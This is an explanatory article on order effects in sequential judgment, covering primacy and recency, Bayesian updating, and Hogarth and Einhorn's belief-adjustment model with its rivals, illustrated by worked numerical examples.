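# Order Effects in Sequential Judgment and the Belief-Adjustment Model

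## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An order effect is a difference in someone's final judgment that comes only from the order in which they received the same evidence. Psychologists have studied order effects since the 1920s, first in persuasion and later in impressions of people, legal verdicts, beliefs about causes, and auditing. The effect is called primacy when early evidence influences the final judgment more than late evidence, and recency when late evidence has more influence.

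The best-known demonstration is Asch's (1946) *Forming Impressions of Personality*. Asch described a person to 34 students as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. A second group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order. He read each list twice, with about five seconds between words. The students then wrote a short sketch of the person and picked fitting terms from a checklist of opposites. Most students who heard the good traits first described an able person with some shortcomings, while most who heard "envious" first described someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities. The middle traits, "impulsive" and "critical", also tended to seem like merits in the first order and faults in the second.

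Asch read both orders to a further 24 students, with the unfavourable order first. Fourteen said their impression had changed, and ten said it had not. Some of the ten explained that they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds.

These were small groups, and later work still finds the effect, but smaller than its fame suggests. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, ran five experiments with 2,882 participants and found a small primacy effect for lists of descriptive words. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an open catalogue of replications, lists Sullivan's result as mixed, alongside two other attempts that concern the described person's warmth, not order. One of them tests a "primacy of warmth", meaning that warmth outranks other traits. The effect may vanish when people judge real behaviour instead of adjectives. *There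 is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) had 1,395 people judge videos of 200 others in ten situations and found no primacy in preregistered analyses. Judgments of the later situations matched the overall impression more closely, but that need not be recency, since a viewer's judgment of the tenth situation also reflects the previous nine.

Asch's students gave their judgment after the last item, which is called end-of-sequence responding. In step-by-step responding, the judge states a judgment after every item. The response method can determine whether an order effect appears at all. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and varied which side went first. Among those who answered after every item, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the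 prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, a clear recency effect. Order made no detectable difference among those who answered only after each block of four, though their condition was only roughly end-of-sequence because they gave two judgments. The belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992, is largely a theory of why the two response methods produce different results. It treats the current belief as an anchor from which the next adjustment starts.

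### Why order should not matter in the simplest case

Suppose the claim is that a used car's engine is sound, and that its truth does not change as evidence comes in. There are three items of evidence, and they are independent given the state of the engine, meaning that someone who already knew whether the engine was sound could not use one item to predict another. The strength of each item is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the item if the engine is sound divided by its probability if the engine is bad. A good compression test might be four times as likely with a sound engine, so its ratio is 4, and a complete service record twice as likely, so its ratio is 2. An oil leak might be four times as likely with a bad engine, so its ratio is ¼.

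Bayes' rule, probability theory's rule for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio of each item of evidence as it arrives. The odds for a buyer who starts at even odds change as follows, with probabilities in brackets.

| Order of the evidence | Start | After the first item | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, record, leak | 1 (0.50) | 4 (0.80) | 8 (0.89) | 2 (0.67) |
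| Leak, record, test | 1 (0.50) | ¼ (0.20) | ½ (0.33) | 2 (0.67) |

The two buyers disagree sharply along the way but agree at the end, because 4 × 2 × ¼ is 2 in any order. Log odds are the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and using them turns this multiplication into addition. In base 2, one unit is a doubling of the odds, so the three items are worth +2, +1 and −2, which add up to +1 in any order. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, sets out the same algebra for two signals and adds that a Bayesian who pools them and updates once ends at the same odds as one who updates after each.

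Evidence of the same strength can change a probability by different amounts depending on when it arrives. The leak lowers the buyer's confidence by 30 percentage points when it comes first and by only 22 when it comes last, though it lowers the base-2 log odds by 2 both times. Anyone who compared successive steps in percentage points would therefore wrongly find an order effect in a perfect Bayesian.

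A judge can be wrong without being sensitive to order. Benjamin describes biased updating with two exponents, c on the likelihood ratio of the new evidence and d on the judge's prior odds. Bayes' rule sets both to 1. On the log scale the exponents become multipliers. A judge with c = 0.5 and d = 1 gives every item half the weight it should have, and ends at +0.5, a probability of 0.59, in either order.

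When d is below 1, each new item reduces the weight of everything learned before it. Benjamin's algebra for two signals multiplies the second by c and the first by c × d. Extending it to three items gives the first a multiplier of c × d². His meta-analysis of experiments in which people inferred the contents of a bag from a sample puts d at about 0.60. If a buyer applied that figure at every step and gave each new item full weight (c = 1), the leak-last order would end at 0.36 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 − 2 = −0.68, a probability of 0.38. The leak-first order would end at +1.88, a probability of 0.79. Constantly underweighting existing beliefs can therefore produce strong recency.

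The figure is only an illustration, because it comes from samples that people saw all at once, while the derivation assumes a judge who starts each update from the last stated belief. Benjamin tentatively concludes that people mostly do this. A judge who instead returned to the initial belief each time and pooled all the evidence would show no order effect, however small d was.

### Two ways to measure it

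The more common method compares final judgments for mirrored sequences, which present the same items in opposite orders. Asch's two lists are a mirrored pair. Many experiments use a looser version that swaps whole blocks. Qiao and Lagnado, for example, swapped the prosecution and defence sets but kept the order within each set. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) describes the usual design in research on causal learning. Participants typically see a cause that promotes an effect in the first half of the series and prevents it in the second, or the reverse, so that its average influence is zero. A final judgment that leans towards the first half then counts as primacy, and one that leans towards the second half counts as recency. Rottman and Zhang note that these leanings have usually been slight, so people seldom ignore either half.

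The other method estimates a position weight for each place in the series, that is, how much an item there moves the final judgment. It starts from a weighted sum:

J = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here J is the final judgment, x₁ to xₙ are the item values in order of appearance, the w's are the weights, and w₀x₀ is the judge's opinion before the first item. Researchers estimate the weights by regressing many final judgments on the items that led to them. Weights that fall from the first item to the last indicate primacy, and weights that rise indicate recency.

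*How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018) used a design that makes the regression almost trivial. Eighty children, aged about six and nine, drew four cards one at a time. In one version of the task, each card stood for a month in which a child in a story had been nice or naughty, and the participant judged how good that child had been all year. The study used all 16 possible sequences of nice and naughty cards, with eight for each participant. Each position therefore holds a nice card in half the sequences, whatever the other positions hold. The weight of the second card is the difference between the average judgment for the eight sequences with a nice second card and the average for the eight with a naughty one.

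The design also allows a check on the weighted sum, because if it is right, the effect of the second card should not depend on the first. Schlottmann found strong recency when the children answered after each card and none when they answered once at the end. The recency was short-lived, and the children also built up a stable belief that reflected all the cards. Only step-by-step answers can reveal a pattern like this, because they let a researcher repeat the regression after each card and measure how much of a card's influence remains after later ones.

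Comparing a sequence with its mirror image can miss order effects. Reversing a series swaps the items at opposite positions, so the difference between the two final judgments depends only on how much the weights of opposite positions differ, first from last, second from second to last, and so on. Suppose a judge weights four items 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, with good items scored +1 and bad ones −1. The order good, good, bad, bad gives 0, and so does its mirror image, because the judge's primacy and recency cancel out. A judge with four equal weights also gets 0 on both. The order good, bad, bad, good separates the two judges, giving 0.20 for the uneven one and 0 for the even one, but it is its own mirror image and so never forms a pair. Estimating the weight of each position would show the difference.

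Order effects can also cancel out between people. Asch tried a second pair of lists, in which the dubious trait "evasive" came before or after six other, mostly favourable traits, and the result was less clear. Some students who heard "evasive" last pushed it into the background or left it out, while others reported that it had changed their entire idea of the person. The group average describes neither reaction. Pooled position weights have the same weakness, since judges with falling weights and judges with rising ones can average out to a flat line. Fitting each judge separately solves the problem but requires many more sequences per judge.

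Position weights assume that an item has the same value wherever it appears in the sequence. Asch thought this assumption was wrong. On his account, the first traits set a direction and the listener interprets later ones to fit it, so "critical" means something different after "intelligent" than after "envious". A regression with fixed values would show that change of meaning as a change in weight. Qiao and Lagnado's data may show something similar. They asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not. The step-by-step judgments were close to what Bayes' rule gives from those answers, even though order affected the verdicts. Part of the order effect may therefore have come from how strong each item seemed when it was presented, though small deviations from Bayes' rule could also have added up over seven updates.

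### Two effects that are easy to confuse with it

Primacy and recency are also terms from memory research, where they describe the serial-position curve. People recall the first and last items of a list best and the middle ones worst, a finding that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century experiments on himself. The curve plots how often people remember an item, while a position weight measures how far the item moved a judgment. Asch warned that he did not mean primacy in Ebbinghaus's sense.

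Recall and judgment can correlate if the judge forms an opinion afterwards from what they can recall, which is memory-based judgment. They can be independent if the judge forms an impression as the evidence arrives and keeps updating it, which is online judgment. The judge can then keep the impression after forgetting the items that produced it. Schlottmann summarizes the research on adults as showing that recall and judgment correlate when something prevents online updating and are often independent otherwise.

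Order effects can also be confused with a bias that arises when judges compare candidates seen one after another, such as two essays or two answers to the same question. People making such comparisons often favour one position. Gustav Fechner was probably the first to report this bias, according to van den Berg, Lindskog and colleagues (2017), who discuss it for judgments of which of two displays has more dots. An order effect, in the sense used here, depends on the sequence of evidence about a single thing. A rater who weighs every line of each essay evenly, and so shows no order effect, could still prefer whichever essay came first.

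### When order carries information

Uneven weights are an error only when order is irrelevant to the question. Order often matters because the thing being judged may have changed. Rottman and Zhang give the example of diphenhydramine, an allergy drug that makes many people tired at first but stops doing so after several days of use. Someone deciding whether to take it tomorrow should give the last few days extra weight, while someone who wants the average over the whole period should weight every day equally. Rottman and Zhang cite an earlier experiment by Matute and colleagues in which participants roughly averaged all the data when they judged the strength of a cause but relied on recent data when they made predictions. How uneven the weights should be depends on how fast the world changes and how well the judge remembers.

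Later items may also repeat earlier ones. If a second mechanic has copied the first one's report, whichever report the buyer reads second adds almost nothing. A careful judge will then change their opinion a good deal early and little late. Schlottmann points out that everyday evidence is often redundant in this way, so it is efficient to settle on an opinion quickly.

A speaker may also choose the order and put the most important trait first. The listener then has a reason to weight that trait more, which might explain primacy in lists like Asch's. Sullivan tested this by telling some participants that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had shuffled it. She found no evidence that such reasoning explained the effect.

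Order effects are hardest to measure when the order is part of what happened. Copying a file and then deleting the original is careful work, but deleting the original first leaves nothing to copy. Such dependencies are common in the work of an AI agent, a program that pursues a task through a series of actions. A rater, who may be a person or another model, reads or watches the agent's trajectory, the full step-by-step record of what it saw and did in one episode, and gives it a label such as a score, a pass or fail, or a preference. A reversed trajectory would describe a different episode, so if it received a different label from the original, the difference could be a correct response to different events.

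## The belief-adjustment model and its predictions

Hogarth and Einhorn presented their model in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). It describes a judge who keeps one current belief and moves it up or down as each item arrives, without going back over the earlier items. Every move follows the same equation:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ [s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is the belief after the kth item of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The belief just before that item, Sₖ₋₁, serves as the anchor, and S₀ is the opinion before any evidence. The judge gives the item, xₖ, a subjective value s(xₖ), which may differ from its true strength. The belief rises if this value is above a reference point, R, and falls if it is below. The adjustment weight wₖ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the difference that is added to the belief.

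Both R and wₖ can depend on the current belief, so the same item can have different effects at different points in a series. Most of the model's predictions come from this.

### Evaluation and estimation encoding

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish two ways a judge can read an item of evidence. In the first, evaluation encoding, the judge reads it as for or against a claim, such as the claim that a defendant is guilty. The reference point R is 0, and the item's subjective value s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1. Even a weak favourable item can then only raise the belief, and an unfavourable one can only lower it.

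In estimation encoding, the judge places the item on the same scale as the belief and notices whether it lies above or below the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. The reference point R is therefore Sₖ₋₁, and s(xₖ) runs from 0 to 1. This encoding suits questions about an amount, such as how likeable someone is overall.

How a person encodes an item can reverse its effect. Suppose someone's opinion of a restaurant is 0.8 and the next review is mildly positive. If they encode the review as evidence that the restaurant is good, its value might be +0.2, and their opinion rises. If they encode it as an estimate of how good the restaurant is, its value might be 0.6, and their opinion falls.

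### The contrast rule

The weight depends on the current belief, and in opposite ways for bad and good news:

- for a negative item, whose value is at or below R, wₖ = α Sₖ₋₁
- for a positive item, whose value is above R, wₖ = β (1 − Sₖ₋₁)

The constants α and β are the judge's sensitivities to negative and positive evidence. Each ranges from 0, for a judge who ignores such evidence, to 1, for one who is fully sensitive to it. A negative item lowers a high belief more than a low one, and a positive item raises a low belief more than a high one. Hogarth and Einhorn call this the contrast effect. The rule also keeps the belief between 0 and 1, since a negative item can lower it by at most its current value and a positive item can raise it by at most the remaining distance to 1.

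Suppose a judge with full sensitivity (α = β = 1), evaluation encoding and a starting belief of 0.5 receives one item worth +0.4 and one worth −0.4.

| Order of the items | Start | After the first item | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, then −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| −0.4, then +0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

When the positive item comes first, it has a weight of 0.5 and raises the belief by 0.20, to 0.70. The negative item then has a weight of 0.7 and lowers the belief by 0.28. In the other order, the negative item lowers the belief by 0.20 and the positive item then raises it by 0.28. Both orders produce a recency effect, because the first item moves the belief in the direction that increases the second item's weight.

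The size of the gap does not depend on the starting belief. Let the positive item have strength p, the negative item strength n, and the starting belief be S. The two final beliefs are:

- positive first: [S + p(1 − S)] (1 − n)
- negative first: S(1 − n)(1 − p) + p

Subtracting the first from the second leaves p × n, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A judge who started at 0.9 would end at 0.56 or 0.72 depending on the order, so the gap is the same. With lower sensitivities the gap is α × β × p × n, so someone half as sensitive to positive evidence would show half the recency. The gap also grows with the strength of the two items. Consistent with this, the experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) produced larger recency when the conflicting items lay further apart in value.

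By contrast, the order of consistent evidence, in which every item points the same way, does not affect the final belief. Each positive item of strength p multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by (1 − βp), and multiplication gives the same result in any order. With β = 1 and a starting belief of 0.5, items of +0.4 and +0.2 reduce the distance to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the belief ends at 0.76 in either order. Negative items multiply the belief itself, so their order does not matter either. Accounting researchers were working with these predictions before the 1992 paper appeared. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, drew on a 1990 version that predicted strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence. The auditing study *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) took the prediction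 for consistent evidence from a 1989 version.

The prediction for consistent evidence holds only under evaluation encoding. Suppose the same judge reads two items as estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, both above the starting belief of 0.5. If the 0.9 comes first, the belief rises to 0.70, and the 0.6 then counts as negative evidence and lowers it to 0.63. If the 0.6 comes first, the belief rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. The judge therefore shows recency even though both items favour a figure above the starting belief.

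Equal evidence also changes a Bayesian's probability by different amounts depending on the starting point, so the contrast effect is not an error in itself, but the pattern is different. The oil leak in the used-car example lowered a Bayesian's confidence from 0.50 to 0.20 but only from 0.89 to 0.67. Under the contrast rule with full sensitivity, an item that lowers belief from 0.50 to 0.20 must have a strength of 0.6, and it would lower a belief of 0.89 to 0.36. Bad news therefore has little effect on a Bayesian who is nearly certain, whereas in Hogarth and Einhorn's model it lowers a judge's belief most when the judge is nearly certain.

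### One answer at the end

A judge who waits until the last item can make a single adjustment for the whole set:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ [s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

Here s(x₁, …, xₖ) is a single value for all the evidence, which might be a weighted average of the items. The judge forms no intermediate beliefs, so a later item cannot gain weight by contrast with the belief formed from earlier ones. Order can matter only through how the judge combines the items or what the judge uses as a starting point.

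Someone without a prior opinion, for instance, may anchor on the first item and then adjust once for the rest. Take four estimates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, whose average is 0.5. The anchor is 0.9 and the other three average about 0.37. To end at 0.5, the judge must give the adjustment a weight of ¾, because it covers three of the four items. With a weight of ½, the judge ends at about 0.63, or at about 0.37 if the same items come in the opposite order. This is primacy, and it occurs because the adjustment is too small. A weight above ¾ would produce recency.

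The model's predictions depend on whether people update their belief after each item or combine all the items at the end. A judge who must answer after every item has to update step by step, but a judge who answers only once could do either. Combining everything at the end requires keeping all of it in mind, which is manageable for six adjectives but hard for six witness statements. Updating along the way requires remembering only the current belief. Hogarth and Einhorn therefore expect people to process complex items step by step even when they give only one answer, and so to show the recency effect that comes with step-by-step processing. They consider items more complex when each contains more information and when the judge is less familiar with the task.

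### What the model predicts

Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for evaluation tasks are as follows.

| Evidence | Series | Items | Answer after every item | One answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Mixed | Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Consistent | Short | Simple | No effect | Primacy |
| Consistent | Short | Complex | No effect | No effect |
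| Either | Long | Either | Force toward primacy | Force toward primacy |

A short series has 2 to 12 items, and a long one has 17 or more. Hogarth and Einhorn based these cutoffs on their classification of earlier experiments, not on the model's equation. Series of 13 to 16 items fall in neither category, so the model makes no prediction for them.

When all the evidence points the same way, an order effect means that the final belief depends on whether the stronger or the weaker items come first. In a short series of simple, consistent items, a single answer at the end can produce an order effect that step-by-step answers would not. In step-by-step answers, each item multiplies the remaining distance to the end of the belief scale by some factor, and the order of the factors does not change the result. People who answer once at the end form one overall value for the set, which may give the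 early items more weight.

The complexity of the evidence changes the model's prediction only when the judge answers once, at the end of the series. When the judge answers after every item, the model predicts the same order effect for simple and complex evidence, because answering each time already forces step-by-step processing. The model's sharpest prediction is that asking for an answer after every item should turn primacy into recency in short, mixed series of simple items.

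The prediction in the last row is less definite than the others because a "force toward primacy" pulls judgments towards the early items without guaranteeing that the final judgment favours them. In a long series of mixed evidence with step-by-step answers, the contrast rule still pushes towards recency, and the outcome depends on which force is stronger.

### Why long series should favour early evidence

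The contrast rule alone predicts recency rather than primacy in a long series. Suppose a judge who starts at 0.5 receives 20 positive items and then 20 negative ones, each with a strength of 0.1 after adjusting for sensitivity. The positive items multiply the distance to 1 by 0.9 twenty times, which raises the belief to 0.94. The negative items then multiply the belief by 0.9 twenty times, which lowers it to about 0.11. In the reverse order, the belief ends near 0.89. The recency effect is far larger than in the two-item example because each block of 20 acts like one item with a strength of 0.88, so the gap between the orders is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77.

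Hogarth and Einhorn produce a force toward primacy by also assuming that sensitivity to new evidence falls as the series goes on. Suppose the effective strength of an item starts at 0.3 and falls by 15% with each item. The 20 positive items again take the belief to 0.94. But the 21st item has a strength of only 0.012, and the 20 negative items reduce the belief by just 7%. The judge's final belief is about 0.87, or about 0.13 if the negative items come first.

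The two judges agree almost exactly after the first 20 items but differ in how much they still respond to the rest. How quickly sensitivity falls therefore determines the direction of the order effect. With the same starting strength of 0.3, the positive-first series ends as follows.

| Fall in strength per item | Belief after 20 positive, then 20 negative items | Order effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | Recency |
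| 10% | 0.70 | Primacy |
| 15% | 0.87 | Primacy |

The balance reverses at a threshold between 7% and 8%. The equation does not give the rate for a particular person or task, and fatigue, boredom or accumulating evidence could each raise or lower it.

Falling sensitivity can also reverse the order effect in a series of two items. In the example with +0.4 and −0.4, the two orders give the same final belief if sensitivity falls from 1 for the first item to about 0.71 for the second, and any steeper fall gives primacy. The prediction of recency for short, mixed series with step-by-step answers therefore depends on people staying nearly as sensitive to the second item as to the first.

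### Anderson's averaging rule

The main rival account in the 1960s and 1970s came from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who found that many judgments behave like weighted averages. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, writes the judgment as the sum of the item values, each multiplied by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. One of the terms is a neutral initial impression. An average always lies between the lowest and highest values it combines, whereas independent evidence for the same claim should often lead to a more extreme belief than any single item would.

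Lopes proposed that people do not compute averages at all. They adjust the old judgment to somewhere between itself and the value of the new item, and a pattern of averaging emerges from the repeated adjustments. This is estimation encoding in Hogarth and Einhorn's terms, because with R = Sₖ₋₁ their equation becomes:

Sₖ = (1 − wₖ) Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ s(xₖ)

Whether this gives primacy or recency depends on how wₖ changes. The judge ends with a plain average, counting the initial impression as one item, if the weight is ½ for the first item, ⅓ for the second, ¼ for the third and so on. Weights that fall faster than these give primacy. A constant weight of ½ gives strong recency, because the last item makes up half of the final judgment and the one before it a quarter. To study this kind of integration, Anderson in 1964 read out two-digit numbers and asked people for the average so far after each one.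 *Number averaging behavior* reports strong primacy when people gave their estimate only at the end.

The contrast rule is a kind of averaging. With evaluation encoding, a positive item of strength p changes the belief S to (1 − βp)S + βp × 1, and a negative item of strength n changes it to (1 − αn)S + αn × 0. The new belief is therefore a weighted average of the old belief and either 1, certainty that the claim is true, or 0, certainty that it is false. The stronger the item, the more weight the 1 or 0 has. In Lopes's account, the judge averages the old belief with the item's own value, which is usually between 0 and 1.

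The two versions differ most clearly when a weak item follows a stronger one that supports the same claim. Lopes's example is a choice between a bag with 70 red and 30 blue poker chips and another with the colours reversed. A sample of 7 red and 1 blue is about 160 times as likely from the mostly red bag. A later sample of 5 red and 3 blue is still about 5 times as likely from that bag, so Bayes' rule requires more confidence that it is the source. The contrast rule with evaluation encoding also gives an increase. Adjustment towards the value of the sample gives a decrease, because the second sample has a lower proportion of red chips than the first.

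Lopes tested this in two experiments, with 41 and 39 students. They judged how a milling machine was working from two samples of ten parts, rating their belief after each. Many revised in the wrong direction when weaker support followed stronger, as the adjustment account predicts, and there was strong recency. In the experiment where the machine produced either 75% large or 75% small parts, the ratings after the first sample closely matched the share of large parts in it. A Bayesian who saw 6 large parts out of 10 would be 90% sure that the machine was producing 75% large parts, because that sample is nine times as likely from such a machine as from one producing 75% small parts. Lopes suggests that the students started from the sample proportion.

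These students had to say which of two claims was true, which seems to be an evaluation task, yet their ratings look like estimates. Responses to neutral information also suggest estimation. Lopes cites experiments by James Shanteau and a colleague in which samples that favoured neither hypothesis moved people's judgments back towards the middle. Under evaluation encoding, a neutral item has a value of 0 and would not change a judgment. The encoding a question seems to require is therefore a poor guide to the one people use, and the model's predictions for consistent evidence depend on the encoding.

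### Einhorn and Hogarth's earlier versions

The contrast rule first appeared in work on causal explanation, where the only evidence was negative. Einhorn and Hogarth (1983), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Inference*, asked how people judge that one thing caused another. A hammer strikes a watch and the glass breaks, so the hammer seems the obvious cause. If the scene is a watch factory that tests its glass with hammers, a defect in the glass becomes a plausible rival, and the case for the hammer weakens. In their model, people start from the strength of the first explanation and subtract something for each rival in turn:

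Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ − wₖ₋₁ × (strength of rival k), with wₖ₋₁ = (Sₖ₋₁)ᵃ

The exponent a can be 0 or any positive number. Einhorn and Hogarth wrote it as α, which stands for something else in the 1992 model. At 0, every rival counts in full, however strong the explanation is. At 1, the weight equals the current strength, which is the 1992 rule for negative items with full sensitivity. Because the strength is below 1, an exponent above 1 makes the weight smaller than the strength, which Einhorn and Hogarth describe as underweighting disconfirming evidence. An exponent between 0 and 1 makes the weight larger than the strength. Whenever a is above 0, a strong explanation loses more to the same rival than a weak one does.

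The exponent also affects whether order matters. Suppose an explanation has a strength of 0.8 and its rivals have strengths of 0.6 and 0.2. With an exponent of 1, it ends at 0.26 in either order. With an exponent of 2, it ends at 0.38 if the stronger rival comes first and 0.40 if it comes last. The difference is small, but it shows that the later prediction of no order effect for consistent evidence requires weights exactly proportional to the belief.

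Einhorn and Hogarth tested the equation by having people rate an explanation and then rate it again after each of two rival explanations. They estimated the exponent from the first two ratings and used it to predict the third. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test covered two scenarios and only downward adjustments, so it did not show how well the equation handles mixed evidence.

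Einhorn and Hogarth's 1983 model of conflicting evidence did not account for order. It concerned witnesses who disagreed, for example about the colour of a car in a hit-and-run accident. In that model, people start from the share of reports that favour a claim and adjust it for the results they can imagine having received instead. The adjustment is smaller when there are more reports. Because the formula uses only the number of reports on each side, three witnesses for blue followed by one for green give the same result as one for green followed by three for blue. The 1992 belief-adjustment model treats favourable and unfavourable items in one sequence, so it can predict an order effect when they conflict.

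### How much the model rules out

A common objection is that the model can fit an order effect in either direction. This is true of long series if sensitivity may fall at any rate, because the model can then accommodate primacy, recency or no effect. A researcher who finds primacy can conclude that sensitivity fell quickly, and one who finds recency can conclude that it fell slowly. With constant sensitivities and evaluation encoding, however, the model cannot produce primacy for two conflicting items, since the final beliefs in the two orders differ by α × β × p × n, which can never favour the early item.

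Researchers also have freedom in interpreting how the judge read and processed the evidence. If consistent evidence produces recency, they can say that people used estimation encoding. If a single answer at the end produces recency, they can say that the items were complex enough to make people update step by step. Either explanation may be correct, but adopting it only after seeing the result weakens the test.

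The reference point, R, can also be a free parameter. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied cases in which weak evidence for a claim lowers belief in it. Their 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average, after a contestant who wanted the answer "longer" or "shorter" had shown them one stick. Among the two-thirds who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first, a stick that only slightly favored the contestant's side moved belief the other way. The equation can produce this effect only if R can differ from 0. If R is 0.3, for example, an item worth +0.2 counts as negative, and a fully sensitive judge who starts at 0.5 drops to 0.45.

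Barnett and colleagues fitted both versions to the judgments people made after the first stick, along with their own model, in which listeners reason about why a speaker chose that evidence. They compared the models on a measure that penalizes flexibility, with lower scores being better. The version with R fixed at 0 scored 57.7, and the version with R free scored −13.3, the same as the simplest form of their own model. A form that also used each participant's expectations about the contestants scored −16.4, a small improvement given standard errors of about 9. A better argument for their model than its fit is that it predicts who will show the effect, whereas a free reference point only allows for it. Because they fitted only first judgments, the comparison tests the reference point but not the effect of order.

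Researchers could answer much of the objection by fixing the parameters from other evidence before predicting an order effect. Einhorn and Hogarth did a simple version of this in the 1983 test, where they estimated the exponent from two ratings and predicted a third. A researcher could likewise measure how quickly sensitivity falls over a long series of consistent items, then use that rate to predict the result for mixed items.

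Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, extended the model by adding a parameter for confidence in a belief. In the extended model, greater confidence makes people cling to the belief, which favours primacy, while lower confidence leaves more room for the contrast effect and recency. She varied confidence through experience and the amount of information, and used participants' stated confidence to predict how order effects would differ between groups. The predictions held for 50 auditing students but not for 85 experienced auditors, who showed recency whenever they showed an order effect.

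The predictions are also difficult to check one factor at a time, because most of them concern combinations of factors. For example, the model predicts that complexity matters only in short series with a single answer, and that the response method matters differently for mixed and consistent evidence. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington, 2005) reviewed the accounting research that used the model and found mixed results, and it noted that most studies did not consider how the variables interact. *A Comparison of the Belief-Adjustment Model and the Quantum Inference Model* (Trueblood and Busemeyer, 2010) compared the model with a competing account based on quantum probability. In such a comparison, fitting the observed direction is weak evidence for a model that could have fit either direction, unless the measure of fit penalizes flexibility.

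## Bayesian accounts of when early or late evidence deserves more weight

The belief-adjustment model describes how people revise their beliefs, not how they should. The used-car buyer reached the same odds in either order because the engine's state never changed and the buyer carried each belief forward in full. If the state being judged changes, or earlier beliefs are only partly carried forward, a reasoner who follows probability theory can still reach a belief that depends on order. Both cases favour late evidence, so primacy needs a different explanation.

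### Recency in a world that can change

Suppose the water in a well is either safe or contaminated, and may switch between weekly tests. The probability of a switch in any week is the hazard rate, H. Someone who was 80% sure last week that the water was safe should be less sure before this week's test. If H is 0.1, the probability that the water is safe now is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The first term is the probability that it was safe and stayed safe, and the second is the probability that it was contaminated and switched.

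Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, built a model of decision-making on this idea. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018), a review, has the rule in a form equivalent to this one:

Lₙ = eₙ + log { [(1 − H) Oₙ₋₁ + H] / [H Oₙ₋₁ + (1 − H)] }

Lₙ is the log odds after the nth item, eₙ is the log of that item's likelihood ratio, and Oₙ₋₁ is the odds after the previous item. The second term is the old belief, discounted for the chance of a switch. At H = 0 it equals the old log odds, so the evidence adds up. At H = 0.5 it is 0, because last week's water gives no information about this week's, and only the newest test counts.

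The size of the recency effect between these extremes depends on H. Suppose three weekly water tests have the same strengths as the used-car evidence. Two favour safe water, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 2, and one favours contamination, with a ratio of ¼. A tester who starts at even odds ends with these probabilities that the water is now safe.

| Hazard rate | Order 4, 2, ¼ | Order ¼, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
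| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

All of these answers are correct for someone who knows H. The two orders describe different histories, and a bad result from this week is worse news than one from two weeks ago.

When the hazard rate H is above 0.5, the water usually switches between safe and unsafe from one week to the next. If H is 0.7, a tester who was 80% sure last week that the water was safe should now put the probability at only 38%, so last week's evidence that the water was safe is now evidence that it is unsafe.

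The rule discounts strong beliefs more than weak ones. With H at 0.1, a belief of 0.60 loses about a fifth of its log odds before the next item, while a belief of 0.99 loses more than half. However strong the past evidence, the belief at the start of the next week cannot exceed 0.90, because there is always a one-in-ten chance of a switch. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) points out that earlier models only approximate an ideal observer, because in them a fixed fraction of the belief leaks away at each moment.

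People seem to follow something like this rule. Glaze and colleagues tested them on two tasks, one that required combining evidence across trials and one that required combining it within a trial. Participants' decisions on both were consistent with discounting that depends on the hazard rate, H. An observer can also apply the rule with the wrong H, a case that *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (2019) works out mathematically. Someone who assumes that H is 0.1 when the truth never changes will show recency in an ordinary laboratory task because of a wrong assumption about the world, not faulty reasoning.

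### Recency from underweighted beliefs

A judge may also discount old beliefs without thinking that anything has changed. The weighted-prior model describes this with the two exponents from Benjamin's 2018 review, written as multipliers on log odds:

posterior log odds = w₁ × prior log odds + w₂ × evidence

Each item's evidence is its log likelihood ratio, and the posterior after one item becomes the prior for the next. Only w₁, the weight on the prior, creates an order effect, because it applies again at every update. With w₁ = 0.88, the first of eight items is discounted in seven later updates, so its final weight is 0.88⁷, or about 0.41, times that of the last.

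A prior weight of 0.88 is realistic. In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) report it as the average across eight experiments where people saw several samples and stated a belief after each. The average evidence weight was 0.53. The prior weight of 0.88 fits the sequential case better than the 0.60 from experiments with a single sample, and it implies much milder recency.

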